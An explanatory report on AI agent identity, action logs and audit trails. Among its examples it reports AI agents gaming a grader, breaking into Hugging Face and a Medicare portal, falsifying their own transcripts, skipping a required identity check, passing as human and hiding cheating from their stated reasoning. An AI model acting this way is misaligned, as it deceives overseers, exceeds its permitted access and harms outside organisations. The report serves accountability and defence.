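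Developers who work with the Ethereum blockchain are building public registries of agents. One proposal, ERC-8004, has separate registries for identity, reputation and validation. *Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that only two of 13 Ethereum proposals specifically about AI agents had reached final status, but notes that developers often deploy drafts in real products. If identifiers are free, one fraudster can inflate reputation scores by creating a hundred agents that praise each other.

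### What happened when AI models ran the check

Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues tested decentralised identifiers with agents in two simulated organisations. In each organisation, an agent and an issuer had to verify each other before the issuer gave the agent a credential. In a third task, agents from the two organisations verified each other. Ordinary software made and checked the signatures, but the agents' AI models controlled the procedure by following written instructions.

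The team ran each of the two internal tasks 100 times per model, and the task between organisations 10 times. The models, all from OpenAI, included GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o. GPT-4.1 almost always finished the task between organisations and one of the internal tasks. It usually failed the other internal task, although the instructions for the two internal tasks were nearly the same. Models did not retain data they had already received, waited indefinitely for messages or misspelled parts of a credential, which made its signature invalid.

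These failures were a nuisance, but they didn't let an unverified agent in. That happened in one run out of more than 800, when an agent failed to prove its identity and the two agents agreed that checking only one side was enough. They then issued the credential, against their instructions.

One failure is too few to estimate a rate, and newer models have replaced the ones in the test. The failure is still worrying because it happened without an attacker. A login system that occasionally accepts a polite excuse is unreliable, and a real impostor would repeatedly try to talk the other agent out of the check.

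Ordinary code should run the check and refuse to continue if it fails, as AP2 requires for mandates. Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues plan to move credential exchange into such code and leave the model to decide when to contact another agent and which credentials to share.

That change would also save time. Looking up identifiers and running the software tools took less than 1% of the total time, and most of the rest was spent waiting for the models. Xu and colleagues tested AgentDID on a trial version of Ethereum and reported delays measured in seconds and transaction fees below one dollar. A delay of a few seconds is acceptable at a checkout but would be annoying on every page of a shop. Web Bot Auth doesn't use a ledger, and a busy site can check one signature, then give the agent a short-lived session pass for its next requests.

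### Few agents identify themselves

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) covers 30 deployed agents and found only one, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, that signed its requests. Six explicitly used Chrome-like names and home or local internet addresses, which made them look like human visitors. For 21 of the 30, the Index found no documentation that they told users or third parties by default that they were AI.

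Some operators advertise that their agents can pass as human. BrowserUse, which makes software for browsing agents, promotes its ability to get past anti-bot systems and browse "like a human". Sixteen of the 30 agents had no clear statement about how they treat access rules such as robots.txt, the file that lists which pages of a site bots may visit.

The Index relies on available documentation, and more agents may have started signing since. It surveys agents, so it doesn't show how many websites check signatures. Because almost no operators sign and almost no site owners check, neither group has much reason to start. Cloudflare can ease this by checking signatures for the sites it protects, so their owners don't have to install anything.

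Identifying an agent also has a downside for its user. *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (2026), which covers sites that show agents different content from what people see, argues that the names vendors now volunteer will remain a liability until agents can prove what they are. Proof would stop impostors from using these names, but a dishonest shop could use the same proof to pick out agents and show them a higher price or a hidden instruction.

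### Amazon, Perplexity and the agent that would not give its name

Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser with an AI assistant that can shop for its user. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that its AI products weren't authorised to use the Amazon store. According to *Tool or Intruder* (2026), an account of the case by the law firm Ropes & Gray, Perplexity declined to include an identifying string in its requests that would have let Amazon recognise and block the assistant.

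Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) says Amazon's terms require AI agents to identify themselves and stay on the public part of the site. A shopping assistant that obeyed both conditions couldn't place an order from a customer's account. If Comet's assistant had identified itself, it would have been shut out.

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the main US anti-hacking law and a similar California law. In March 2026 a district court temporarily barred Comet's assistant from the store. On 4 August the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals lifted the ban. It reasoned that the user is the one who "accesses" Amazon, using the assistant as a tool. The assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions back, but only the user's own browser communicates with Amazon.

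The court kept the ruling narrow, writing, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI." An agent that contacts a shop directly from its operator's servers might get a different result. The court also said that Amazon can still enforce its terms of service as a contract. On 10 September the court left the August ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

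Amazon then turned to contract law. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September, which accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that its own servers contradicted. The evening before, Amazon had started blocking Muse, Meta's assistant. Amazon says Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing and appears to capture and store customers' credentials. When Meta launched Muse, it said the agent can't see passwords or payment methods.

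Amazon also has commercial reasons. It complains that agents bypass the personalised recommendations on its pages, and Flanagan points out more generally that an agent can complete a purchase without its user seeing an advertisement or an offer to upgrade. A signature would have let Amazon identify exactly which requests came from Muse and block them more precisely, but it wouldn't have settled whether Amazon should let Muse in.

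The dispute makes it hard to treat an unsigned agent as an impostor. Comet's assistant was shopping at the request of real customers, but a fraudster's bot would look much the same to a site that saw only a Chrome-like browser name and a home IP address. If sites use identification mainly to exclude agents, honest operators will keep imitating human visitors, and fraudsters will be harder to find among them.

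### Could sites use agent identifiers to track people?

Web Bot Auth reveals little about a user if everyone who uses the same agent shares its key. A shop then learns which agent product is visiting, much as it now learns that a visitor uses Chrome. Meunier and Major advise operators to use a key that represents a company or a role, because a key tied to one person could be used to track them.

More specific credentials bring back the risk of linked records that Flanagan raised. If a person's agent uses the same decentralised identifier at a pharmacy and a job board, the two sites can combine their records on that person.

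Giving an agent a different identifier for each site makes it harder for sites to link a customer's records. A pharmacy can still recognise a returning customer, but its records don't share an identifier with a job board's. Many login systems already offer this for people. It works less well for shopping, where the customer's name, card and delivery address connect the records anyway.

Selective disclosure reduces what each site receives. The agent keeps its credentials and shows only the part a site needs, so a wine shop could learn that the buyer is over 18 without seeing a date of birth. But if the agent shows every shop the same signature from the issuer, that signature itself becomes an identifier. To avoid this, the agent needs either a newly signed copy of the credential for each shop or a method that produces a different proof each time.

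To get an anonymous credential, an agent creates a random token and disguises it mathematically. An issuer that knows the agent signs the disguised token. The agent then removes the disguise, which leaves a valid signature on a token the issuer has never seen. A shop can check that the issuer approved the visitor and that nobody has used the token before. Even if the shop and the issuer combine their records, they can't work out which agent it was.

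Anonymous authentication protects honest and dishonest users equally. If an anonymous agent misbehaves, the shop can't block it or report it to anyone who could, although the issuer can limit how many tokens each agent gets. Web Bot Auth doesn't include anonymous authentication, so a shop that wanted it would need a separate system.

A shop could accept anonymous tokens on its product pages, where it only needs to stop visitors from overloading the site, and ask for a name and address at checkout.

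### Who decides which agents get in?

A signature from an unknown address doesn't help a shop much, so most shops will want someone else's list of trustworthy agents. Whoever keeps a popular list gains power over the agents on it. Cloudflare, which wrote the Web Bot Auth draft with Google, filters traffic for many sites. Google also makes its own agents. Visa decides which agents its protocol recognises. Many shops could turn away a small developer's agent because it isn't on a list, even if the developer follows the published standard perfectly.

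Defenders of Web Bot Auth can point out that it doesn't require a list. Any operator with a website can publish a key and start signing requests, without registering with anyone or making an agreement with the sites it visits. A shop can verify the signature itself and build its own record of how the agent behaves.

Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier (2026), in *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth*, propose a standard card on which an operator describes its agent's identity, purpose, expected request rate and keys. The companion registries are lists that refer shops to such descriptions. Since the format is open, a trade association, a consumer group or a rival of Cloudflare could publish its own list, and a shop could use several. (One of the draft's authors works at Amazon, which shows that a company can help to write an identification standard while it blocks other companies'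 agents.)

Credentials can also come from several issuers. A shop might accept a verifiable LEI from one agent and Visa's approval from another, so no single refusal would shut an agent out everywhere. Website security certificates work similarly, in that many organisations issue them and a site rejected by one can go to another. But a certificate is useful only if the major browsers trust its issuer, which gives a few browser makers much of the power.

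Agent lists could develop the same way. A shop owner who has never heard of Web Bot Auth will probably keep the default settings of the site's security provider, even if there are ten registries to choose from. An open format lets others compete with a dominant list, but it doesn't give rejected developers an explanation or a way to appeal.

Websites are also gatekeepers. A shop that can identify every agent can reject the reckless ones, but it can also reject any agent that compares its prices with a competitor's. When the Ninth Circuit lifted the ban on Perplexity, it said that keeping the ban "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026).

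## What should an agent's action log contain, and who can trust it?

Suppose the owner disputes the €4,800 payment a week later. Even a bank that can identify every agent then needs a record of what the agents read, what they did and who allowed it. Its ordinary server log has one line about the payment:

```
2026-12-05T10:00:41Z 198.51.100.7 user=owner@firm.example
  POST /payments 201
```

The log line records the time, an internet address, the account, the type of request and a code showing that the request succeeded. The bank's payment records add the amount and the payee. All of these details are consistent with the account's owner making the payment at a keyboard.

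### What a useful record contains

An investigator would want nine things:

| Field | Question it answers | In the bank's ordinary records? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time | When did it happen? | Yes |
| Agent instance | Which running copy acted? | No |
| Principal | For whom? | Only as an account name |
| Authority relied on | What allowed the agent to do this? | Only that someone had logged in |
| Tool called | What did the agent use? | Yes, the payment interface |
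| Inputs | What did the agent send, and based on what? | The amount and payee, but not the invoice |
| Result | Did it work? | Yes |
| Approval reference | Which human decision covers this action? | No |
| Link to the previous step | What led to it? | No |

The company that runs the payment agent could have written this record, shortened here and with invented names:

```
{"event_id": "act-3", "trace_id": "invoice-4471", "parent_id": "del-2",
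 "timestamp": "2026-12-05T10:00:41Z",
 "actor": "https://payco.example/instances/payment-7",
 "on_behalf_of": "owner@firm.example",
 "delegation_chain": ["owner@firm.example", "purchase-12", "payment-7"],
 "authority": "owner's banking password, received from purchase-12",
 "tool": "bank.example/payments",
 "inputs": {"amount": "4800.00", "currency": "EUR", "iban": "DE02...",
   "invoice_sha256": "9c1f..."},
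 "result": {"status": "paid", "bank_reference": "TX-88213"},
 "approval": null}
```

The `authority` line is the most damaging one for the two operators because it shows that the agents shared a password. The record mentions the password but doesn't include it, because a log that copied every input word for word would give the firm's banking login to anyone who could read the log.

The empty `approval` field is useful too. If the field were missing, an investigator couldn't tell whether nobody had approved the payment or the software didn't record approvals.

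`parent_id` points to an earlier record, del-2, in which the purchasing agent handed over the job. That record should point to when the owner gave the agent a scanned invoice and told it to "deal with this". The invoice's hash lets an investigator confirm that the file in the firm's inbox is the one the agent read.

### What OpenTelemetry records

Many companies already collect data on how their software runs through OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that defines a common format for it. OpenTelemetry describes each operation as a "span" with a start and an end, and links the spans of one job into a "trace". Its "semantic conventions" standardize field names so that tools from different vendors can read the data.

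OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* includes fields for the agent's identifier, name and version, the conversation it is working in and the model it uses. A companion OpenTelemetry document, *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, covers tool calls, with fields for the tool's name and the call's identifier, arguments and result.

The arguments and the result are recorded only if the operator opts in, because they may contain sensitive data. By default, a trace of the €4,800 payment would show that the agent called a transfer tool at 10:00:41 and whether the call failed, but not the amount or the account.

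The tool-call fields also omit the principal, the authority the agent relied on and any human approval. An operator can add its own fields for these, but other companies' tools won't be able to interpret them. *The OTel GenAI Spec Has an Implicit Reader*, a commentary from TinyFish, a company that builds web agents, points out that nothing in the conventions ties an approval to the action it authorised. It also notes that the fields can record what an agent costs to run but not whether anyone enforced a cap.

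These gaps make sense for a format that helps developers find faults. A developer who wants to know why an agent is slow can also keep only a sample of the traces to save storage. An investigator needs all of them, since a missing trace may contain the action under investigation.

The conventions are still changing. Datadog's *OpenTelemetry News* (2026) reports that the project moved them to their own repository in June 2026. According to Wang's *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (2026), they still had "Development" status in late August, and the new repository had no official release. An operator who adopts the field names now will probably have to rename some of them later.

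### What the ISO/IEC standard asks for

ISO and IEC, two international standards organisations, are preparing ISO/IEC 24970, a logging standard for all AI systems. In the draft they circulated for a vote, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a log entry can include a timestamp, its source, a code for the type of event, the data itself and a severity level. Errors, unusual inputs, possible attacks, user requests and human interventions can all trigger an entry.

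The draft lets the organisation that builds a system decide much of what to log. The organisation must select events according to risk, and explain and justify its criteria in the technical documentation. The draft requires links between events only where they are necessary to manage risk, relevant to the system's purpose and technically feasible. Two companies could both follow the draft and keep quite different records of the same payment. The draft allows this latitude because, according to its introduction, developers can't fully know what is worth logging until a system is running.

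The documentation must specify how the system handles failures, for example what it does when the log's memory is full. This requirement is especially relevant to agents. An agent that keeps paying invoices after its log has stopped working is badly designed, and a buyer could find this out from the documentation.

*Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in June that the international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, had reached its final draft, while a related European standard was at an earlier stage. *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from Germany's standards body, DIN, still lists ISO/IEC 24970 as work in progress.

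### From a log to an audit trail

ISO and IEC define an audit as a "systematic, independent and documented process" for gathering evidence and judging it against set criteria. A log is only evidence for an audit, and it may be poor evidence. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) notes that traditional logs typically capture events such as "payment executed" without linking them to what the user wanted, who approved it or how the job passed from one agent to another. The paper, an individual draft that the IETF has not adopted, proposes a way to make those links across companies.

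They illustrate the need with a user who asks for a cheap flight. The user's agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the user ends up with a business-class ticket that can't be cancelled. To claim a refund, the user has to show which of the three agents went wrong.

The draft proposes four types of record:

| Type | What it captures | In the invoice story |
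| --- | --- | --- |
| Interaction | Prompts, instructions, approvals and refusals | The owner says "deal with this" |
| Delegation | One party giving authority to another, with its limits | The purchasing agent hands the job to the payment agent |
| Action | A call to a tool or service | The payment agent transfers €4,800 |
| Authorization transition | A change in what an agent may do | None, because nobody granted or changed a permission |

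Authorization transitions matter because an agent's permissions can change while it works. Suppose the owner had given the agent a formal limit of €5,000 and then, an hour after the payment, lowered it to €500. An investigator who looked only at the current setting would conclude that the agent had broken its limit. Replaying the transitions in order would show which limit applied at 10:00:41.

Each participant writes its own records, so something has to connect them. Kühlewind and Birkholz call this the audit context. It travels with each request, either inside the access token or in headers like these, whose names are provisional:

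```
POST /payments
Audit-Trace-ID: invoice-4471
Audit-Parent-ID: del-2
Audit-Actor: payment-7
Audit-On-Behalf-Of: owner@firm.example
Audit-Delegation-Chain: owner@firm.example, purchase-12, payment-7
```

If the bank saves the trace identifier with its record of the payment, an investigator can later find every record of the job at all three companies. The context alone proves nothing, since an agent could send false headers, so the draft keeps the signed version of the delegation chain in the access token.

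Two optional additions make a record more trustworthy. A record can include or refer to an attestation, which is signed evidence about what software was running and helps show where the record came from. It can also include a receipt from a transparency log, an append-only list that ideally belongs to someone other than the agent's operator. The receipt shows that the record existed, with exactly this content, when the log accepted it.

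Independence matters because, according to Kühlewind and Birkholz, an agent that records itself can produce useful telemetry but can't settle a dispute with a third party. Their draft allows each agent to run its own record store and exchange copies with the agents it deals with, which is simpler but requires more trust in the operators. *AGTP-LOG* (Hood, 2026) goes further than the four record types and has the platform that operates the log sign every entry. A hijacked agent can't forge log entries because it doesn't have the signing key, but an operator that runs both the agent and the platform still can.

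### Making later changes detectable

Suppose the payment company realises that it will be blamed and wants to change `"approval": null` to `"approval": "owner"`. In a plain text file, nobody would notice. A tamper-evident log makes such a change detectable, and the simplest kind is a hash chain:

```
h(i) = H( h(i-1) || r(i) )
```

Here r(i) is record number i, H is a hash function such as SHA-256, and the two bars mean joining two pieces of data end to end. Each hash depends on the current record and the previous hash, so if the company edits record 3, h(3) and every later hash change.

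A hash chain doesn't stop a company that controls the whole log from editing record 3 and recomputing all the later hashes in moments. The chain helps only if someone else already holds a copy of a later hash. For example, the payment company could send its newest hash to the bank every hour. The bank learns nothing about the records from a hash, but it can later show that the company's log no longer matches it.

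A chain is inconvenient when an outsider wants to check a single record. To connect record 3 with the latest hash in a log of a million records, the outsider has to recompute nearly a million hashes and needs data about every record in between, which may belong to other customers.

### Proving one record among a million

A Merkle tree solves this by hashing records in pairs, then hashing the pairs of hashes, until a single hash called the root is left. With eight records it looks like this:

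```
                     root
              /                \
          h1234                h5678
         /     \              /     \
      h12       h34        h56       h78
     /  \      /  \       /  \      /  \
    h1  h2    h3  h4     h5  h6    h7  h8
```

The log's operator signs the root and publishes it. To prove that the €4,800 payment is record 3, the operator hands over the record and three hashes: h4, h12 and h5678. The owner's lawyer, or a program working for the lawyer, then does the following:

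1. Hash the record itself to get h3.
2. Join h3 and h4, and hash them to get h34.
3. Join h12 and h34, and hash them to get h1234.
4. Join h1234 and h5678, and hash them to get the root.

If the result equals the signed root, the lawyer has confirmed that record 3 was in the log with exactly this content, without seeing any of the other seven records. Changing even one character of the record would produce a result that doesn't match.

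In a Merkle tree, doubling the number of records adds only one hash to the proof that a given record is in the log. A proof for one record among a million needs about 20 hashes (2^20 is 1,048,576), or 640 bytes at 32 bytes per hash. Public logs of website security certificates have used Merkle trees for more than a decade.

A similar short proof can show that today's tree contains all of yesterday's records unchanged, with new ones added at the end. A dishonest log operator could still keep two trees and show one to the bank and the other to the owner, each with valid proofs. The bank and the owner can catch this by comparing the roots they received. Kühlewind and Birkholz also suggest registering important records with several transparency logs and checking that the logs agree.

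### Records that were false or missing from the start

Hashes and receipts can't detect a record that was false when it was written. If the payment company writes `"approval": "owner"` for a payment the owner never approved, the record gets a hash and a receipt like any other, and every check succeeds. The checks also can't detect an event that nobody recorded. A gap in the numbering can reveal a deleted record, but a payment that the agent made outside the logging software never had a number, so it leaves no gap.

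Registering records quickly leaves less time to forge them. Kühlewind and Birkholz want important records registered before they leave the system that produced them, or as soon as the network allows. Once a record is registered, the company can't rewrite it after learning of a customer's complaint. But the company may know of a mistake within seconds, possibly before the record is registered, and an intruder who controls the machine can falsify records as the machine writes them.

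Records held by the other party are a better check on omissions. The bank sees the request as it arrives, whatever the agent's operator claims to have sent. If the bank's log contains transfer TX-88213 and the payment company's log doesn't, something is wrong with the second log. If the payment company says the owner approved the payment on a phone, the bank can look for the approval in its own records.

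However, each party has only some of the information. The bank never received the invoice, and the purchasing agent's operator may not know which account finally got the money. The bank also has a reason not to be candid, since it may owe a refund if it failed to make a required check. One remedy is for the bank to return a signed receipt containing a hash of the request. The agent's operator can keep the receipt, so the bank can't later deny what it received.

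An agent that clicks through the bank's website leaves less evidence, because the bank records a browser session without any audit context. The operator may keep screenshots, which the ISO/IEC draft allows as free-form entries, but matching hundreds of them to the bank's records is slow.

Kühlewind and Birkholz concede that their design can't handle a service that refuses to record what happened, or operators who collude across every role.

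### Can the computation prove itself?

A verifiable execution trace is a record with evidence that a particular program produced it. One way to provide that evidence is hardware attestation of the logging code, so that an altered program can't write records that appear to come from the approved one. Kühlewind and Birkholz add that the log can also record when such evidence is unavailable.

A cryptographic proof of computation needs no special chip. The operator publishes a short proof that an output came from a particular model and input, and a bank can check it without rerunning the model or seeing its internals. Making these proofs takes a lot of computing time. Sun, Li and Zhang (2024), in *zkLLM*, needed up to 15 minutes to prove one run of a model with 13 billion parameters, and an agent may call a much larger model hundreds of times in a single job.

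Either method could show that the genuine payment agent received the invoice and decided to pay it, but not that the invoice was genuine, because the false account number came from outside the agent. Proofs of execution are most useful when someone suspects the operator, for instance when a customer thinks the company used a cheaper model than the one it advertised.

### Should the agent's own reasons be in the log?

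Many AI models write out a chain of reasoning before they act. The audit draft would let interaction records include this text where the model exposes it. In the invoice story, it might read, "The supplier is familiar and the amount is in line with earlier orders, so I will arrange payment." An investigator would want to see that sentence, but it may not give the agent's real reason for acting.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic tested whether models' stated reasoning reveals what influenced their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer. When the hint changed the model's choice, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. Newer models have replaced both, and the test used quiz questions rather than payments. Still,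 a hidden instruction in an invoice resembles one of these hints, and an agent that obeyed it might log a sensible reason for its action without mentioning the instruction.

Pressure to produce clean logs could make this worse. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI penalised a model during training whenever its reasoning revealed a plan to cheat. With enough of this training, the model kept cheating but stopped revealing it in its reasoning. A developer that trains its agents to write reassuring log entries similarly risks teaching them to leave misbehaviour out of the log.

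Despite these findings, the log should keep the model's stated reasons. A model's statement that it is about to break a rule is valuable evidence, even if other models break rules silently. The reasons sometimes also show how an honest mistake began, such as with a misread date. The log should store them separately from facts that other systems can confirm, and label them as text from the model. The approval field needs a reference to an actual approval, so a line like "the user agreed to this" in the agent's reasoning should never fill it.

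A record of what the agent read allows a better test of why it acted. An investigator can give the same model the same invoice many times, with and without the suspicious passage, and compare how often it pays. This works only if the operator kept the invoice, the instructions and the exact version of the model. The result is a probability, because the same model can respond differently to the same input.

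### Logs full of other people's secrets

All these details make the log dangerous. It could contain the firm's prices, its suppliers' bank details and whatever its staff typed to the agent. If the agent handles medical appointments or job applications, the log would contain much more sensitive information. An intruder who can't get into the agent might steal the log instead, and an employer could use it to watch its staff.

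The first way to protect sensitive data in a log is to record less of it. Software can remove passwords, card numbers and names before it writes an entry, which is safer than cleaning up the log afterwards. By default, OpenTelemetry leaves out instructions, inputs and outputs. For systems in live use, it recommends storing this content separately, with its own access controls, and putting only a reference in the trace.

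Kühlewind and Birkholz would similarly let the transparency log hold a hash of a conversation while the operator keeps the conversation itself. Anyone who later receives the text can check it against the hash. But if a value is short or predictable, someone can work it out from a plain hash by guessing. An amount below €10,000, for example, has only a million possible values in cents, and a laptop can hash them all within seconds to find the match. The operator should therefore add a long random number to each value before hashing it, and store that number with the content.

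Logging a hash of the content and a random number, instead of the content itself, also helps with deletion. People in the EU can often require a company to erase their data, but an append-only log is designed to keep every entry. If the operator deletes the content and the random number, the hash stays in the tree and the old proofs still work, but nobody can practically recover the data from the hash. Whether the remaining hash still legally counts as personal data may depend on what else the company holds.

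Even with its content hashed, a receipt still reveals that an interaction took place and when. The trace identifier that lets an investigator follow a job across companies also lets the companies follow it. The delegation chain shows the bank which other agents the firm uses. Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest using a different identifier for each service, encrypting identifiers so that only an auditor can read them, or replacing the chain with a meaningless code at the company boundary. All three make it harder for the bank to investigate by itself, since it would need the firm or the auditor to translate the identifiers or the code.

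Access rules determine who can read the content that remains. The firm should be able to see everything its agents did on its behalf. The bank needs the records of its own payments. The agent company's engineers can usually fix faults without reading invoices. An outside investigator could receive one job's records with their Merkle proofs, and nothing about other customers. The log should also record who has read it.

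How long to keep records is harder to settle, because early deletion protects privacy but disputes often start late. EU payment law generally gives customers up to 13 months to report a payment they did not authorise. If an operator deletes invoices after 30 days and an owner complains after 60, the operator can no longer check the invoice against the hash in the log. It makes sense to keep evidence of payments for the full 13 months and delete records of the agent's other daily work much sooner.

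## Do action logs help to detect, explain or deter harm?

Keeping payment records for 13 months is worthwhile only if someone uses them. Investigators can use them to explain a loss, and monitors can use them to detect one in progress. People who know about the log may also behave better. Evidence for one of these uses doesn't establish the others. The best evidence concerns explanation, and much of it comes from a single incident.

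### What the Hugging Face records revealed

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. Agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other began to coordinate through an improvised message board, and hundreds of them joined an attack that broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to OpenAI's offices for six days. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, relied mainly on two records:

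- a copy of the message board, with more than 70,000 messages and files
- about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and the reasoning it wrote out before acting

Investigators used the logs to establish that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack. An unreleased research model accounted for roughly 95% of the agents involved, and GPT-5.6 Sol for the rest. The investigators could also reconstruct the order of events and show how one agent's discovery spread to hundreds of others.

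The investigators needed both records. The agents had made up their own names on the board, so the investigators traced messages to their senders by finding the matching actions in the transcripts. They also checked the transcripts against the board by drawing 100 messages at random and looking for the action that had produced each one. They estimated that the transcripts covered a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

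The agents' written reasoning helped to explain why they broke in. According to Wijk and colleagues, they mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. Their actions alone would suggest that they were trying to steal the answers to the test. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended. OpenAI's own analysis is consistent with this. Its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

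Experiments have shown that a model's stated reasoning can omit things that influenced the model. In this case the agents wrote openly about cheating, and the investigators found little sign that they tried to disguise this reasoning, but agents in the next incident may not be as open.

### What the investigators could not establish

The transcripts gave approximate start and end times for each agent but no times for individual actions. The investigators reconstructed the action times and checked their method against exact times that OpenAI retrieved for 20 actions. They never found out why a large share of the agents stopped at about the same time early on 12 July.

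Most transcripts were also missing a small part of the agent's activity, partly because restarts had erased recent history. Some agents had communicated through other channels. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator access to the system that stored it. Wijk and colleagues thought it unlikely that agents had altered the messages in any important way, but couldn't rule it out.

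In at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, an agent had falsified the record so that it showed one command while a different one ran. Every case the investigators found was a small and obvious test, but a more careful forgery would have been harder to find. A hash chain wouldn't have exposed the false entries, because they were already false when the system wrote them. OpenAI reports that no tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use. That is hard to reconcile with the 96 transcripts, unless those logs are different from the record OpenAI gave the investigators.

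There was also too much text for the investigators to read themselves. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that AI models process. The investigators delegated most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They used roughly $400,000 of computing credits that OpenAI provided. One of these agents missed a large amount of data, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Another played down a malicious code change that an attacking agent had submitted with a harmless-looking description. Wijk and colleagues saw no clear case of an analysis agent lying, but weren't confident they would have caught one.

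OpenAI set the dates, agreed on the questions, and could redact non-public information. Commenters on the version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* posted on the forum LessWrong objected to calling the investigation independent. One wanted investigators to have the kind of access and editorial freedom that US air-crash investigators have. The investigators took no payment apart from the credits, and state that their report notes any case where OpenAI removed something important to their conclusions. They also admit that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators in affected some of their decisions about wording and redactions.

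I think the investigation is good evidence that detailed records can explain a complicated incident, but weaker evidence that ordinary logs can. Few companies keep every agent's full reasoning, and a small firm disputing a €4,800 payment won't have three specialists and $400,000 of computing to investigate it.

### Can software find the step that went wrong?

Investigations would be cheaper if software could read the log and identify the mistake. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced a test of this called Who&When, built from records of failed tasks in 127 multi-agent systems. The software has to name the agent most responsible for the failure and the step where the decisive error occurred. An error is decisive if correcting it would have made the task succeed. If several errors qualify, the earliest counts.

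The best method identified the agent responsible for a failure 53.5% of the time and the step where the mistake occurred 14.2% of the time. Some methods did worse than guessing. A long record contains many odd-looking but harmless steps, and the real mistake may look reasonable until much later.

*Abduct, Act, Predict* (2025) improved on this by having the model check its own diagnosis. The model proposes a hidden cause for the failure and the smallest correction that would remove it, then predicts whether the task would have succeeded with that correction. This method found the step that caused the failure in 47% of the records from automatically generated systems and 29% of those from hand-built ones. Models have improved a great deal since 2025, so a current one would probably do better.

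Even perfect accuracy on this test wouldn't settle the invoice dispute. The purchasing agent probably made the decisive error when it trusted the changed account number, but a court might also blame the owner for carelessness or the bank for weak checks, and Who&When has no category for either.

The test also assumes a complete and accurate log, which an investigator of the invoice dispute might not get.

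### How long harmful actions went unnoticed

Explanation can wait for weeks, but a monitor has to notice the harm while someone can still limit it. Three incidents from 2026, all involving OpenAI's agents, have dates precise enough to compare:

| What the agents did | When it happened | When OpenAI recognised it | Delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gained administrator access to an internal store of software packages | 26 June | 5 July | 9 days |
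| Extracted data from Hugging Face's live systems | 11 July | 20 July | 9 days |
| Entered an Australian Medicare statistics portal | 19 June | By 12 August | Up to 54 days |

Three cases from one company are too few for a meaningful average. They also come from research and testing, where OpenAI had turned off some of the safeguards it uses in its products. The table includes only cases that someone eventually found, so it may be missing the longest delays.

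In the first case, OpenAI had both a record and a warning. Its monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, one day after the agents gained administrator access. Staff investigated, connected the activity to a test in which agents were using the package store as a message board, and advised that there was no need to stop the test. It continued until the agents' heavy traffic knocked the store offline on 4 July. An investigation the next day found the intrusion. An internal team had seen agents using such a board in late May, but OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't understand what this meant in early July.

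Hugging Face noticed the break-in by OpenAI's agents before OpenAI did. Hugging Face cut the agents off on 13 July and announced the break-in on 16 July, without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a worried customer. On 19 July, an alert about unusual activity inside OpenAI's systems led the company to its own agents. Staff linked them to the break-in on 20 July, when they found stolen Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files.

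The transcripts existed throughout, but OpenAI's monitoring of agents' reasoning had focused on its internal coding agents, not on research tests like this one. OpenAI says its new monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. Testing a monitor on an attack the company has already studied tends to overstate how well the monitor works, but the claim suggests that the transcripts contained warning signs before the breach.

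### The Medicare portal

The Australian case took longest and involved several delays. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from emails and text messages tabled in parliament. An internal OpenAI agent, asked to research medical spending, got into the portal between about 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI's security team had documented this by 12 August, after a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on 10 September.

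EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026) gives the prime minister's date for the access as 18 June. OpenAI notified Services Australia 84 days after that date, or 83 days in Australian time. About 54 of those 83 days passed before OpenAI had documented the incident, and another 29 passed before it told the agency.

The email went to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, where nobody read it for almost 36 hours. The agency confirmed the weakness on 15 September. OpenAI wrote in the email that the agent had read parts of internal program files and settings, listed files and created a small test file. The company had found "no evidence that the model accessed patient-level records, personal information or credentials".

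So nobody read OpenAI's record at first, and OpenAI then did not share it. The published timeline contains no sign that Services Australia noticed the intrusion before the email. Its systems may have recorded nothing useful, or nobody may have looked. A standard for what agents log would help with inadequate records, but it would not make anyone check them.

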